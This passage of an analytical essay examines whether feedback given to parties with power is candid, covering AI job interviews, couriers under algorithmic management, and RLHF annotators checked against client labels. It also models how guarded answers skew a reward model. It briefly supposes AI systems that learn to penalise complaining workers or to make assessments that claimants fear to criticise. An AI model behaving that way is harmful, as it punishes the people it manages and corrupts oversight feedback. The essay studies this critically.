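None of this measures candor directly, because nobody checked applicants' answers against the truth. In the transcripts, the AI covered more topics and drew out more of the information that recruiters use. But an applicant who talks longer about her call center experience may be telling the truth or making it up.

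The employment figures suggest, indirectly, that any extra lying to the AI was either uncommon or harmless in these jobs. If applicants had lied on a large scale, recruiters would have made more offers to unsuitable people, many of whom should have failed later checks or quit within weeks. But retention rose by more than offers did. The figures give less reason to think that applicants were more honest with the AI. Recruiters try to judge whether someone will leave quickly, so franker answers should have produced hires who stay longer. But starts and one-month retention rose by almost the same percentage, so people who started a job were about equally likely to last the month in both groups.

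When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. This overstates how many people sought it out, because the AI called anyone who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked and then asked for a choice. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview as similarly comfortable and stressful. Some may have been more polite because they gave these ratings to the recruitment firm, but presumably to about the same degree in both groups.

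Some people avoid automated interviews altogether. About 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to speak to an AI. Avery and colleagues found a much larger loss with interviews in which applicants record their answers alone. They randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for American tech jobs to different kinds of interview or to none. Recorded interviews cut the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 points for live online interviews with a person. Many of the best-qualified applicants were among those who left. They left at least partly because of the format, not only because of AI, since human recruiters evaluated some of the recordings. An employer using recorded interviews therefore hears only from people willing to put up with them, who may answer differently from those who left.

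### Do people giving feedback behave like applicants?

This evidence may not apply to other settings because it comes from job applicants, who have a reason to promote themselves. Employers expect them to, and an applicant who doesn't may lose the job to someone who does. A courier rating last week's shifts isn't competing with other couriers and is answering a question about the app rather than herself. People paid to say which of two chatbot answers is better have even less reason to promote themselves.

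The objection is right about the size of the effects, because neither the 27% from Goergen and colleagues nor the increase in fabrication that Lakhiwal and colleagues found can be used to estimate how inaccurate feedback is. Applicants also mostly make claims about themselves, and the experiments don't show that people change their opinions of other things in the same way.

The mechanism may carry over better to feedback. In Goergen and colleagues' experiments, people changed their answers to fit what they guessed an AI would reward, even when the assessment was imaginary or the prize was a place in a research pool. A person giving feedback has the same reason to guess if she thinks her answer will count for or against her. If the courier believes the app favors contented riders, she may also use her rating of the shifts to show that she is easy to work with. But if a respondent's pay and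 prospects don't depend on her answer, and she knows it, the hiring studies give no reason to doubt what she says.

The comparison with hiring may even understate the problem with feedback. Employers know that applicants exaggerate, so they test them and check their backgrounds. A company that reads "91% satisfied" has no test to check that figure against, and it has less reason to want one.

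## What workers tell an AI that manages them

While a job applicant may face an AI's judgment only once, a courier whose app assigns her orders faces it on every shift. Researchers call this algorithmic management. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* defines it as using software, which may include AI, to automate some or all of the tasks that human managers traditionally carry out. The definition covers both a program that drafts a schedule for a supervisor to correct and a delivery app that assigns orders, scores couriers and suspends their accounts with no supervisor involved.

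The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States and found that software for managing workers is already common in most of those countries. But a firm can schedule shifts with software and still leave pay and dismissals to people, so the finding doesn't show how often software has the power to punish workers.

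Managers in the survey thought the tools often improved their decisions, but they also said that accountability was unclear and the tools' logic was hard to follow. If managers struggle to understand a tool, workers can hardly know what it does with their complaints, so sensitivity bias in their answers depends on what they guess it does.

### Speaking up to an imagined algorithmic boss

In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues came close to testing what workers would tell such a system. They asked people in China to imagine having either an algorithm or a human as their boss. In one scenario, the participant works in an electronics factory under an AI system called Leaoid or a team leader called Chen Ming. Either boss has a great deal of control over tasks, appraisals and salary. The boss asks employees whether they are dissatisfied with the boss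 or the company. The participant thinks the boss's own work process is unclear and slows everyone down, and has to decide whether to say so.

The 186 participants in this study also imagined being a platform driver and a sales employee. They rated their willingness to speak up from 1 to 9. The average was 7.13 for the algorithmic boss and 6.70 for the human one, and it was higher for the algorithmic boss in all three jobs. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the same as the average gap Weisband and Kiesler found between computer forms and other ways of asking.

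Wang and colleagues ran two more studies, set in financial companies, in which the boss proposes a plan and asks employees what they think of it:

| Participants | What the boss asks about | Algorithmic boss | Human boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 | Dissatisfaction with the boss or company | 7.13 | 6.70 |
| 99 | A plan for dividing up the work | 7.15 | 6.26 |
| 99 | A plan for ending conflict in the team | 6.96 | 6.63 |
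| 453 | A plan for changing clients' investments | 7.26 | 6.96 |

Only the gap for team conflict could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that people see little point in discussing a quarrel with an algorithm because they doubt it can settle one. But if that were the main reason, people should have been much less willing to speak to the algorithm about the conflict than about the division of work, and their willingness was only 0.19 points lower. Willingness to speak to the human was 0.37 points higher for the conflict. With about 50 people in each group, both differences may be due to chance. The averages fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that people find it more awkward to tell a human boss that he divides up the work badly than to discuss a quarrel between colleagues.

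### Why the algorithm felt safer

In the largest study, participants also rated how fairly the boss would treat them and how safe they would feel speaking openly. The algorithm scored higher than the human boss on fairness (7.53 against 7.05) and safety (7.11 against 6.59). Wang and colleagues propose that people assume machines are impartial, so they expect fair treatment and feel safe enough to speak up. People don't expect a suggestion to hurt an algorithm's pride, whereas a human boss might take it as a challenge or suspect the employee's motives.

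The statistics fit this account, but feeling safer explained most of the difference in willingness. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the difference came from people feeling safer for reasons unrelated to fairness. Just over a quarter came from people thinking the algorithm fairer and therefore feeling safer. Fairness had no significant effect except through safety.

However, one of the statements used to measure safety was "I believe I can express my true thoughts about work to Leaoid." Someone who agrees with that will almost inevitably also say they are willing to express their opinions to Leaoid. The two ratings are so similar that the link between them does little to explain why people would speak up.

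These results complicate the argument's second premise, that a machine removes embarrassment but leaves the consequences. The human and the algorithm had the same control over pay and tasks, yet people felt safer with the algorithm. They may only have expected less awkwardness, or they may also have thought an algorithm less likely to punish a critic, because a human boss who punishes criticism often does so out of annoyance. We can't tell which from the ratings, because Wang and colleagues define psychological safety as covering punishment, criticism and unfair treatment together.

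If people do reason this way, they could be wrong, because an algorithm can penalize critics without being annoyed. Suppose that a delivery company trains its software to favor couriers who are likely to stay, and that couriers who complain tend to leave. The software may then learn to give complainers fewer shifts, even if nobody at the company wanted to punish them.

Participants also had no pay at stake and risked nothing by saying they would speak up. This probably raised the ratings for both bosses, though it wouldn't by itself create a gap between them. In the factory scenario, the researchers described Leaoid as highly capable at reasoning and conversation, but said only that Chen Ming had three years' experience. That may have made Leaoid more appealing to talk to, but it can't fully explain the results, because in the investment scenario they praised both bosses' skills and still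 found a gap.

Most of what participants had to say was also fairly mild. They had ideas for improving a work process or an investment plan, which a sensible boss would want to hear. Telling a boss that its pay system cheats you is riskier, and people may choose differently in that case.

The main limitation of Wang and colleagues' study is that it didn't include an algorithm that had no power over the participants. The study therefore shows which boss people think they would rather criticize, but not how much either boss's power would hold them back.

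### Following a rule set by ChatGPT

Workers might obey an AI boss they don't fear, just because it is in charge. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested whether people obey a pointless rule when an AI sets it. Each participant started with 20 coins worth $0.10 each and lost one every second until they pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a sign on the screen changed from minus to plus, which took 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20 out of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it did not harm anyone else.

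Suri and colleagues told 487 Americans that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 490 that another user of the same online research platform had chosen it. They had predicted that people would obey the human more, but 64.3% of the ChatGPT group obeyed the rule, compared with 63.9% of the other group. With groups of this size, the true difference could still be about six points in either direction. The rates were similar even though participants felt closer to a fellow user (5.7 on an 11-point scale) than to ChatGPT (3.9).

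People seem to take a rule no less seriously when an AI sets it than when a person does. But the person in the comparison was a stranger with no authority over them either, so this doesn't show that they see AI as a strong authority. In an earlier experiment with the same task, 58% obeyed a rule set by the experimenters. People may respond to being told that there is a rule, and care little about who made it.

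The experiment measures whether people obey a rule, not whether they say what they think of it. Someone could wait for the sign to change and then call the rule ridiculous. ChatGPT also had no power to reward or punish the participants. But if most people will give up money to follow a rule with no purpose, a company that manages couriers through an app can't assume they agree with its instructions just because they follow them.

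### Couriers with nobody to tell

Interviews with workers give a much bleaker picture than the imagined scenarios. For *Tensions in algorithmic HRM*, Duggan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 food couriers who worked for three large delivery platforms. Twenty-two were in Ireland, five in the United Kingdom and five in the Netherlands. The researchers found what they call "enforced silence", arguing that couriers often have no real way to speak. Van Dyne and colleagues' three kinds of silence, by contrast, all assume that a worker could speak and decides not to.

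One courier's app froze during a delivery, so he couldn't mark the order as complete, and the platform deducted pay for lateness. He complained through the app's chat and received an automatic message. Another courier waited at least 20 minutes at a busy restaurant, then lost points for punctuality when the customer complained that the food was cold. Couriers can report a restaurant for a long wait, but one said this only sends the restaurant a notification while the courier is still standing there.

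These couriers aren't hiding anything. The one with the frozen app said exactly what had happened, but no person seems to have read it. This differs from sensitivity bias because the company receives too little information rather than false information. Over time, couriers can become resigned. One said he used to complain all the time but no longer bothers, because "you can't change it".

Couriers also enter information into the app as they work, and some of it is false. A courier in the UK said he usually waits until he is well on his way to the customer before telling the app he has left the restaurant, which makes him look fast. He has a reason to do this only because the app judges him on speed, so it is a clear case of someone being less truthful with software that has power over him. A company worried about candor could easily overlook this, because it would probably check its satisfaction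 survey before its delivery times.

Duggan and colleagues believe that platforms may deliberately limit how workers can speak up, because handling grievances costs money and silent workers are easier to manage. This is plausible, but they interviewed only couriers, who can say that they lack a channel for complaints but not why the company didn't provide one. The 32 interviews also don't show how common these experiences are. Some delivery companies do ask couriers for their opinions, as Wolt does every week.

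### Fear and self-blame in Turkey

The couriers in Ireland, the UK and the Netherlands mostly talked about isolation and futility. Fear is much more prominent in Turkey, where Erbil and Özbilgin interviewed 41 couriers, ride-hailing drivers and online freelancers for *Silenced by design* (2026). Most couriers there are legally self-employed, so employment law does not protect them. In 2022, couriers for the delivery platform Trendyol protested and won a 40% pay rise, but participants faced dismissal and lost access to the app.

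One driver, whom the researchers call Pars, had his account suspended for two days for "suspicious activity". The platform never told him what he had done. He says he would never dare complain about a low fee or question a customer's rating now, because his family depends on the income. A 22-year-old courier decided not to report a drunk and aggressive customer because he was afraid that the customer would retaliate with a bad rating, or that the platform would deactivate them both to get rid of the problem.

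These workers meet Blair and colleagues' fourth condition because they expect an unwelcome message to cost them money. Neither could point to a rule that punishes complaints. They were afraid because they didn't know what the platform might do, and a company's promise not to punish critics may not remove that fear.

Other workers blamed themselves. When a 19-year-old courier earned 20% less one week than he had before for the same hours, he first thought he must have been inefficient, because "you start to believe that the algorithm is objective". Wang and colleagues think this belief encourages people to speak up, but it had the opposite effect on this courier, because a worker who trusts the algorithm's judgment sees no reason to complain. If the app had asked him that day why his income fell, he could have answered honestly without telling the company anything about a possible fault in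 its pay system.

Workers in Turkey talk about their problems with each other in WhatsApp and Telegram groups, where they warn colleagues about customers who falsely report missing orders and neighborhoods where the police are stopping couriers. One driver called WhatsApp "our real app". The couriers Duggan and colleagues interviewed use group chats in a similar way. So these workers are willing to share their opinions with people who can't deactivate their accounts. Comparing what the same workers write in such a group with what they tell the platform would directly measure how much they hold back, though reading private chats would raise ethical problems.

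Erbil and Özbilgin argue that the algorithms intensify a silence that already existed, since Turkish governments have restricted unions and strikes for decades. They didn't interview a comparison group with human managers, so they can't show how much the algorithms add. A few participants made the comparison themselves. Fatih, a 48-year-old courier, used to work in a textile workshop where the supervisor was always standing over the workers. He thinks delivery work is better in some ways, but says that if his score drops, "there is no one I can ask".

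The sample may also give too much or too little weight to fear. Many potential participants were reluctant to talk, so the researchers relied on introductions from people they had already met. The most frightened workers may have refused, while workers with grievances may have been more eager than others to take part.

### Which kinds of control go with silence

Algorithmic management combines several functions, and they may not all discourage people from speaking up. *Will Employees Still Speak up Under Algorithmic Management?* (2026) reports a survey of 351 delivery workers and station or administrative staff at stations run by Meituan, a large Chinese delivery platform. They rated how much the algorithm performed each of four functions. Four weeks later, their supervisors rated how much each employee spoke up, for instance by making recommendations about the group's work.

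| What the algorithm does | Correlation with speaking up |
|---|---|
| Prescribes how to do the work | −0.40 |
| Sets the timing of tasks and breaks | −0.37 |
| Tracks and evaluates behavior | −0.36 |
| Gives feedback on results | +0.28 |

A correlation of −0.40 is moderate. It means differences in how much the algorithm prescribes could account for about 16% of the differences in how much people speak up.

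The proposed explanation is how responsible employees feel for improving their work, rather than fear or a sense that speaking up is futile. An employee whose software prescribes every step may conclude that improving the work isn't her job, while feedback on her results suggests that the company wants her to improve something. The survey partly supports this. Employees under tighter algorithmic control felt less responsible for bringing about change, and those who felt less responsible spoke up less. The link between control and lower responsibility was stronger among employees who believe that luck and other outside forces decide what happens to them at work. But the survey didn't measure fear of speaking up, so fear could explain some of the pattern.

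The results also concern what employees tell human supervisors, since the supervisors did the rating. A supervisor could rate an employee as quiet without knowing that she complained to the app every day. The study therefore links management by algorithm to what employees tell other people, and is only weak evidence of what they would tell the algorithm.

The way the researchers ran this survey about speaking up at work is also a problem. Station managers handed out and collected the paper forms, which employees filled in during morning meetings. Each employee wrote a personal code on the form so that the researchers could match the answers over time. The researchers promised confidentiality, but an employee who feared her manager might have softened what she wrote about the company's system.

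Some of the figures look odd as well. Almost 9% of this sample of delivery and station staff supposedly had doctorates. Age and time in the job correlate at 0.86, which is surprisingly high when the average employee had been there only about a year and a half. The overall pattern is plausible, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

In the imagined scenarios, people say they would rather speak up to an algorithm than to a human. In the interviews, people who work under algorithms say they can't speak up, don't dare to or no longer see the point. Both can be true, because Wang and colleagues compared an algorithmic boss with a human one, while the interviewers spoke only to people who already worked under algorithms. A Turkish driver who is afraid to complain to an app might be even more afraid of a human boss who could dismiss him on the spot.

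The difference between imagined and real power probably matters too. Most adults have had a human boss, teacher or parent who took criticism badly, so they can easily imagine what might go wrong with Chen Ming. Far fewer have had software suspend their account, and the rest have to imagine Leaoid from a general idea of machines as impartial. Pars has had his account suspended without an explanation, so he can judge from experience. Wang and colleagues also expect that algorithms may seem less fair as people get used to working under them, and that people may then become less willing to speak up.

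The imagined boss, Leaoid, also asks employees what they think, which the couriers' apps mostly don't do, and the researchers describe it as good at conversation. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why their participants felt safe, while some other research has found that AI bosses make workers feel less safe. If they are right, a delivery platform could get more honest criticism just by asking for it and having a person or an AI give a real reply.

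Whether that would work depends on why a worker is silent. Suppose a delivery app that has never asked for opinions starts asking couriers to rate how it assigns work. The interviews suggest that different couriers would respond in different ways, though no study has followed workers through such a change:

| Why the courier has been silent | Likely response when the app asks |
|---|---|
| Had no way to complain | Says what is wrong |
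| Thinks complaining is pointless | Ignores the question or taps any rating |
| Is afraid of losing work | Gives a high rating |
| Thinks the algorithm is right and blames herself | Gives a high rating and means it |

Only the frightened courier shows the bias described in the argument's first premise. These interviews suggest that couriers like her may be a minority in countries where workers have more legal protection. The platform could learn a lot in those countries by opening a feedback channel and responding to what workers send, though in Turkey the same channel might bring in mostly praise.

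The platform would struggle to tell these couriers apart by their ratings. Promising that the ratings will never reach the software that assigns work should change only the frightened courier's answer, provided she believes it. If a platform made that promise to a random half of its couriers and their ratings fell, the drop would roughly measure how much its power had inflated the ratings. If the ratings stayed the same, either fear played little part or the couriers didn't believe the promise.

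## Whether preference data is given under power

The argument's third premise is that some of the feedback used to train AI comes from people who, like the courier, give their answers to a party with power over them. Developers mostly collect feedback from annotators they pay to judge AI outputs and from ordinary chatbot users. They could also collect it from people an AI system manages, such as couriers, patients or benefit claimants.

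Blair and colleagues' four conditions for sensitivity bias apply to these groups to different degrees:

| Condition | Paid annotator | Chatbot user | Person the system manages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has someone in mind | The client or a reviewer | Often nobody | The company or agency |
| Thinks they can trace the answer | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Usually |
| Thinks they prefer a particular answer | Yes, if they check answers against their own | Rarely | Usually praise |
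| Expects the wrong answer to cost something | Work and pay | Rarely | Shifts, care or money |

### Who has power over annotators

Outlier, a platform run by the American company Scale AI, has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. The workers write prompts and rank answers for customers such as Meta, OpenAI and Google.

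An annotator on such a platform depends on both the client and the platform. The client decides what counts as a good answer and can end the project. The platform controls her account and pay, and uses software to monitor her work.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes the experience of Katya, a content marketer who had lost her work to ChatGPT. An AI interviewed her for Mercor, a company that sells training data, and she had to install monitoring software to get the job. Managers called the customer only "the client", so she never learned whose AI she was training. The project stopped without warning two days after she started. When Mercor offered her another project on a Sunday evening, judging a chatbot's conversations with users, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. She spoke under a pseudonym because, like most of the workers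 in the article, she feared retaliation.

Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that workers often don't know whom they are labeling data for. This may help a little to keep their answers honest, because an annotator can't favor the client's chatbot without knowing which one it is. But she still has to guess what the client wants.

Many annotators can't easily afford to lose the work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour and 86% of whom worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. A union helped run the survey, so unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer. Scale AI told Tech Policy Press that contributors "choose when and how much they work". That flexibility is an advantage, but it doesn't help someone whose account the platform has closed.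 404 Media quotes a worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who lost access to her account and with it the biggest part of her income.

### Monitoring conduct and checking answers

Software can impose some of these penalties automatically. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a notice that Outlier published in August 2026. On monitored projects, software captures the worker's screen about once a minute. If it detects a violation, the worker may lose her account or her pay, and in severe cases a single image is enough. If she refuses the monitoring, she can't do paid work on those projects. In October, noyb, a privacy group, filed five complaints about Outlier's tracking and identity checks. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says that its monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' secrets and keeps payments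 accurate.

This kind of monitoring gives annotators a lot to fear, but it doesn't indicate which of two chatbot answers they should prefer. It can even improve the data if it stops annotators from letting a chatbot choose for them, since those answers don't reflect their own preferences, however free they feel to express them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that contractors who helped train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI tools to do the work.

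Checks that compare answers are more likely to affect candor. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two common ones. In the first, the developer's staff answer some of the questions, and the developer tests annotators against these "gold-standard" labels. The second measures how often annotators agree with each other.

Suppose an annotator compares 200 pairs of chatbot answers. The client has already labeled 20 of them, and she must match at least 16 of those labels to stay on the project. If she honestly disagrees with the client on six, she matches 14 and loses the work. She can't tell which 20 pairs are the test, so the safest approach is to answer all 200, including the 180 that aren't checked, the way she thinks the client would.

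Checking whether annotators agree with each other has a similar effect, except that each annotator now has to guess what the others will say. Honest annotators often disagree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an agreement rate of 63% for annotators working with Anthropic, compared with the 50% expected if people chose at random between two answers. A developer that removed everyone who often disagreed with the rest would lose many people who had said what they thought.

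It is unclear how often developers dismiss annotators for disagreeing, but an annotator may worry about it even if it is rare. AWU-CWA and TechEquity list unclear evaluation metrics among the problems data workers face. An annotator who doesn't know how the platform scores her has more reason to avoid disagreeing.

### Earlier data work in Latin America

The best description of how these pressures work is *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), which predates ChatGPT. It studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, drawing on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients.

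The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average, and they said the local minimum wage was about $1 a month at the time. The platforms paid workers only after they had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, and workers who were banned before then lost the money. One worker, Olivia, had diabetes and paid for her own insulin. She said she couldn't risk losing the job because it was her only income.

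Some instructions made the threat explicit. One document told workers, "We value your individual opinion and review each result", and later warned that "judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid". A worker could reasonably conclude that the client valued her opinion only if the client judged it correct. In Argentina, managers encouraged workers to think about "what the client might want and what would bring more value to them".

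Gonzalo, who labeled hateful posts, came close to describing all four conditions. He said clients had their own standards and marked workers' answers wrong if they didn't meet them. For example, he said clients wouldn't regard "kick the latinos out" as hateful, while a Latino would see it differently. He didn't say which label he chose, but he knew which one the client would accept.

Workers also wrote guides for each other in Spanish, including one on how to label hate speech without getting banned. These guides partly made up for the English instructions, which many workers struggled to read. They may also have led workers to make the same guesses about what clients wanted.

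This study shows that data workers had strong reasons to defer to clients. It doesn't measure how many labels changed as a result, and most of the tasks involved images, posts or search results instead of chatbot answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on psychological strain among annotators, concludes that direct evidence from preference ranking, a newer kind of work, remains limited. An experiment could measure the effect of deferring to clients by telling a random half of the annotators that the client will never score their answers, but no one seems to have published one.

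### Choosing annotators who already agree

A developer can also get the answers it wants by choosing who gives them. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out that OpenAI, in its 2022 account of training models to follow instructions, described selecting evaluators partly for agreement with its researchers' judgments.

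Selection can bias preference data even when every annotator is honest. If 100 people apply and the developer hires the 30 who agree with it most, the data will lean toward the developer's views. Making annotators feel safe wouldn't correct this, because the people who disagree weren't hired. But if applicants know what the test is for, some will pass by guessing what the researchers think, and they have reason to keep guessing after they are hired.

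OpenAI had a sensible reason to select people this way, because it needed annotators who understood the task. Whether selection or agreement checks do harm depends on what the developer wants to learn from annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators may have. They may stand in for the designers and apply the designers' judgment to new cases. They may provide independent evidence, for example about whether a statement is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Or they may represent the public and have some authority of their own to decide how the AI should behave.

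If a developer asks, "Which answer best fits company policy?", an annotator who works out what the company wants is doing her job, and she is being candid because she reports what she believes about the policy. If the question is "Which answer do you prefer?", an annotator who does the same reports her guess at the company's preference instead of her own. The problem arises when a developer asks the second question, grades the answers as if it had asked the first, and describes the result as what people want.

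### Why chatbot users have less to fear

Ordinary users also give feedback, for instance by pressing a thumbs-down button under an answer. Casper and colleagues warn that cost pushes companies toward this free data, which can be biased in other ways.

The second condition often holds, because the company can usually trace a rating to a user's account, but the fourth usually doesn't. OpenAI can restrict or permanently deactivate a user's account. The reasons it gives for warnings include generating harmful content, trying to get around safety systems and sending spam, but not disliking an answer. A user who presses thumbs down on a bad recipe has no reason to expect the company to punish her, and she may get better recipes if it acts on her rating.

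Users might worry more about a chatbot that remembers past conversations. Someone who has called its advice useless might wonder whether it will be less helpful next time. She might also avoid rating an answer about her health if she thinks a rating will lead an employee to read the conversation, but that wouldn't give her a reason to praise a bad answer. With most chatbots she can delete the conversation or switch to a competitor, which a courier can't easily do with her employer.

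People may feel less free to rate a chatbot honestly when someone else controls the account. Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot, and an employee asks it how to complain about her manager. She might rate its answer honestly on a personal account but not on a work account that her employer can inspect. The chatbot's developer has no power over her, but her employer does. If the developer trains on ratings from both kinds of account, it can't assume that people were equally free to answer honestly.

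### People who rate the system that manages them

All four conditions can hold when people rate a system that makes decisions about them. Suppose a government agency uses AI to assess benefit claims and asks each claimant, "How fair was your assessment?" A claimant with an appeal pending thinks of the agency, knows her name is on the file, assumes the agency would like to hear "very fair", and worries that a complaint could hurt her case. If the agency trains the system to get higher ratings, the system may learn to produce assessments that claimants are afraid to criticize.

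Like the villagers hoping for grain, a patient who depends on an AI system to schedule his treatment might both praise the system and exaggerate his pain.

These examples are invented. No publicly documented system appears to train on satisfaction ratings from the people it manages. Delivery companies survey couriers and use algorithms to assign work, but that doesn't show they train the algorithms on the survey answers. Companies rarely publish such details, so the practice could exist without outsiders knowing.

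The closest documented case involves behavior instead of ratings. OECD's *Meta's AI Employee Tracking Tool Raises EU Privacy Concerns* (2026) describes MCI, a tool that collects detailed data on Meta employees' behavior to train AI agents. Meta has power over these employees, and many may know that it is recording them, since the tool led to a backlash. They might avoid shortcuts that look lazy or searches that look disloyal, and an agent trained on the recordings would learn how people work when their employer is watching. But nobody asked the employees what they preferred, and the agents don't manage them.

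Call centers already use AI scoring systems that could collect guarded feedback from workers. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that, according to union representatives in Britain, AI scores of call sentiment can change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers can't see the criteria, and they fear penalties for their tone or accent. Where workers can challenge their scores, they feel less negative about the tools. If a company used those challenges to retrain its scoring system, it would hear only from people willing to dispute a score. Workers who thought a challenge would annoy their manager would accept unfair scores, and the retraining would treat those scores as correct.

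### Concealed and absent preferences

A person may have a preference but not report it (a concealed preference) or have no preference at all (an absent preference). In the second case, their answer tells us little about what they want. Training data can contain answers of both kinds, and the two problems need different remedies.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotations reflect no real preference, and they support this with an analysis of two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI are. One PRISM annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with an ordinary greeting and an offer of help, and rated that same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

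The researchers examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the annotator had no preference in 25 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 44 cases don't show how often annotators lack a preference, because the researchers looked only at pairs of scores that conflicted.

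PluriHarms measured annotators' consistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within one type of harm with how much they varied in random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did. When the researchers removed the inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were random noise around a shared view, the two halves should have had about the same average rating.

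The 18.6% figure needs some care because removing any large group of annotators would flip some close calls. The researchers also simulated panels of only five people, whose verdicts are unstable anyway, and 17 prompts flipped when all five came from the consistent half, compared with 11 when all five came from the inconsistent half. Careful judgment can also look like inconsistency on this measure. Two requests about weapons may differ greatly in how harmful they are, so someone who rates one 20 and the other 90 may have thought harder about them than someone who rates both 80. The result shows that labels depend heavily on whose answers a developer keeps, but the consistent annotators may not be right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

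### Why consistency doesn't reveal guarded answers

A guarded annotator can pass a consistency test by always giving the answers she thinks the client will accept, just like the courier who gives five stars every week out of prudence. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent ratings, even though she isn't rating what the developer had in mind.

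Filtering out inconsistent people can therefore make this problem slightly worse. Suppose 100 annotators judge whether a joke is harmful:

| Annotators | What they think | What they answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Harmful | Harmful |
| 35 | Harmless | Harmless |
| 15 | Harmless | Harmful, because they expect the client to want it |
| 20 | No view | Half say harmful, half harmless |

The developer records that 55% consider the joke harmful. If it identifies and removes the 20 people with no view, the figure rises to 56%, but only 30 of the remaining 80, or 37.5%, really think the joke is harmful. Removing the random answers gives the guarded ones more weight.

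Power can also make people appear to have preferences they don't have. An annotator with no opinion on the joke might answer at random if her answer had no consequences for her. If the platform checks her answers, she has a reason to choose whichever label seems safer and stick to it. She would then pass a consistency test and appear to have a settled view.

To tell whether an annotator was hiding her view or never had one, a developer would have to remove the consequences of her answers and then ask her more than once. If she was hiding a view, she should switch to a new answer and keep giving it, whereas if she never had one, her answers should start to vary. Asking her repeatedly while the client is still grading her can't distinguish the two cases.

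### Does power matter if annotators are judging text?

An annotator who compares two summaries of a news article isn't criticizing anyone who can dismiss her. She may not care which summary wins, and the client presumably wants the better one. On this view, evidence about citizens rating their president or couriers rating their app has little bearing on annotation.

This is a good objection when the answer can be checked. If annotators are asked which of two programs runs or which answer gets a date right, the client wants the correct choice, and fear of getting it wrong encourages them to be careful. In Doyle's experiment with videos of trainers, people accountable for accuracy did slightly better than anonymous raters on one measure. Power can still do harm if the client's label is wrong and an annotator who knows better goes along with it.

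The objection also applies to many questions of taste. An annotator asked which of two poems she likes has little idea which the client prefers, so she has little reason to answer dishonestly. The objection is weaker if the platform scores her on agreement with other annotators. She then has a reason to choose the poem she thinks most people would like, and unusual tastes will gradually disappear from the data.

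It is much weaker for questions about values, such as whether a post is hateful, whether a joke about religion is harmful or whether an answer about abortion is balanced. Annotators often have views on these questions, and they can guess that a large company would prefer the cautious answer. Judging text can also feel personal. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) asked annotators to consider how their social position shaped their judgments. Many felt vulnerable, and some put in less effort, though they seem to have been avoiding painful reflection more than protecting themselves from a client.

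Sometimes the text an annotator judges is about the people who have power over her. Suppose she has to choose between two answers to the question "Do AI companies treat the people who train their models fairly?" One answer is that many of these workers are poorly paid, and the other is that they enjoy flexible work. She may well think the first is more accurate but choose the second because the platform will see her choice.

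The objection doesn't apply when people judge decisions about themselves. If a delivery app asks a courier which of two rosters she would prefer to work, she has a good reason to be honest, since she might get the one she chooses. But if she believes that the app gives more work to couriers who accept late shifts, she may choose the roster with more of them, and the app will wrongly record that she likes working at night.

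## What guarded answers do to a trained model

The argument's fourth premise is that training doesn't average out the distortion, because most guarded answers err in the same direction. A small addition to the usual model of preferences shows how an AI trained on such answers can learn the wrong ranking.

### Adding fear to the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference in value between two options into a probability, using the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. To represent guarded answers, we can add a term for how much each option pleases the party in power:

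$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((v_A - v_B) + k(g_A - g_B)\big)$$

Here $v$ is how much the respondent really values an option, $g$ is how much she thinks it would please the party in power, and $k$ is how much that party's reaction matters to her. If she has nothing to fear or gain from that party, $k$ is zero and the added term disappears.

Suppose couriers compare roster A, which has many late shifts, with roster B, which has few. They rate A 0.5 lower than B, so 38% would choose A if everyone answered honestly. But they believe the app gives more work to couriers who accept late shifts, and this belief adds 1 in A's favor. The difference becomes +0.5, and 62% choose A.

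| How couriers answer | Difference the reward model learns | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly | −0.5 | 38% |
| Honestly, but 20% of answers flip at random | −0.3 | 43% |
| Shaded toward A by 1 | +0.5 | 62% |

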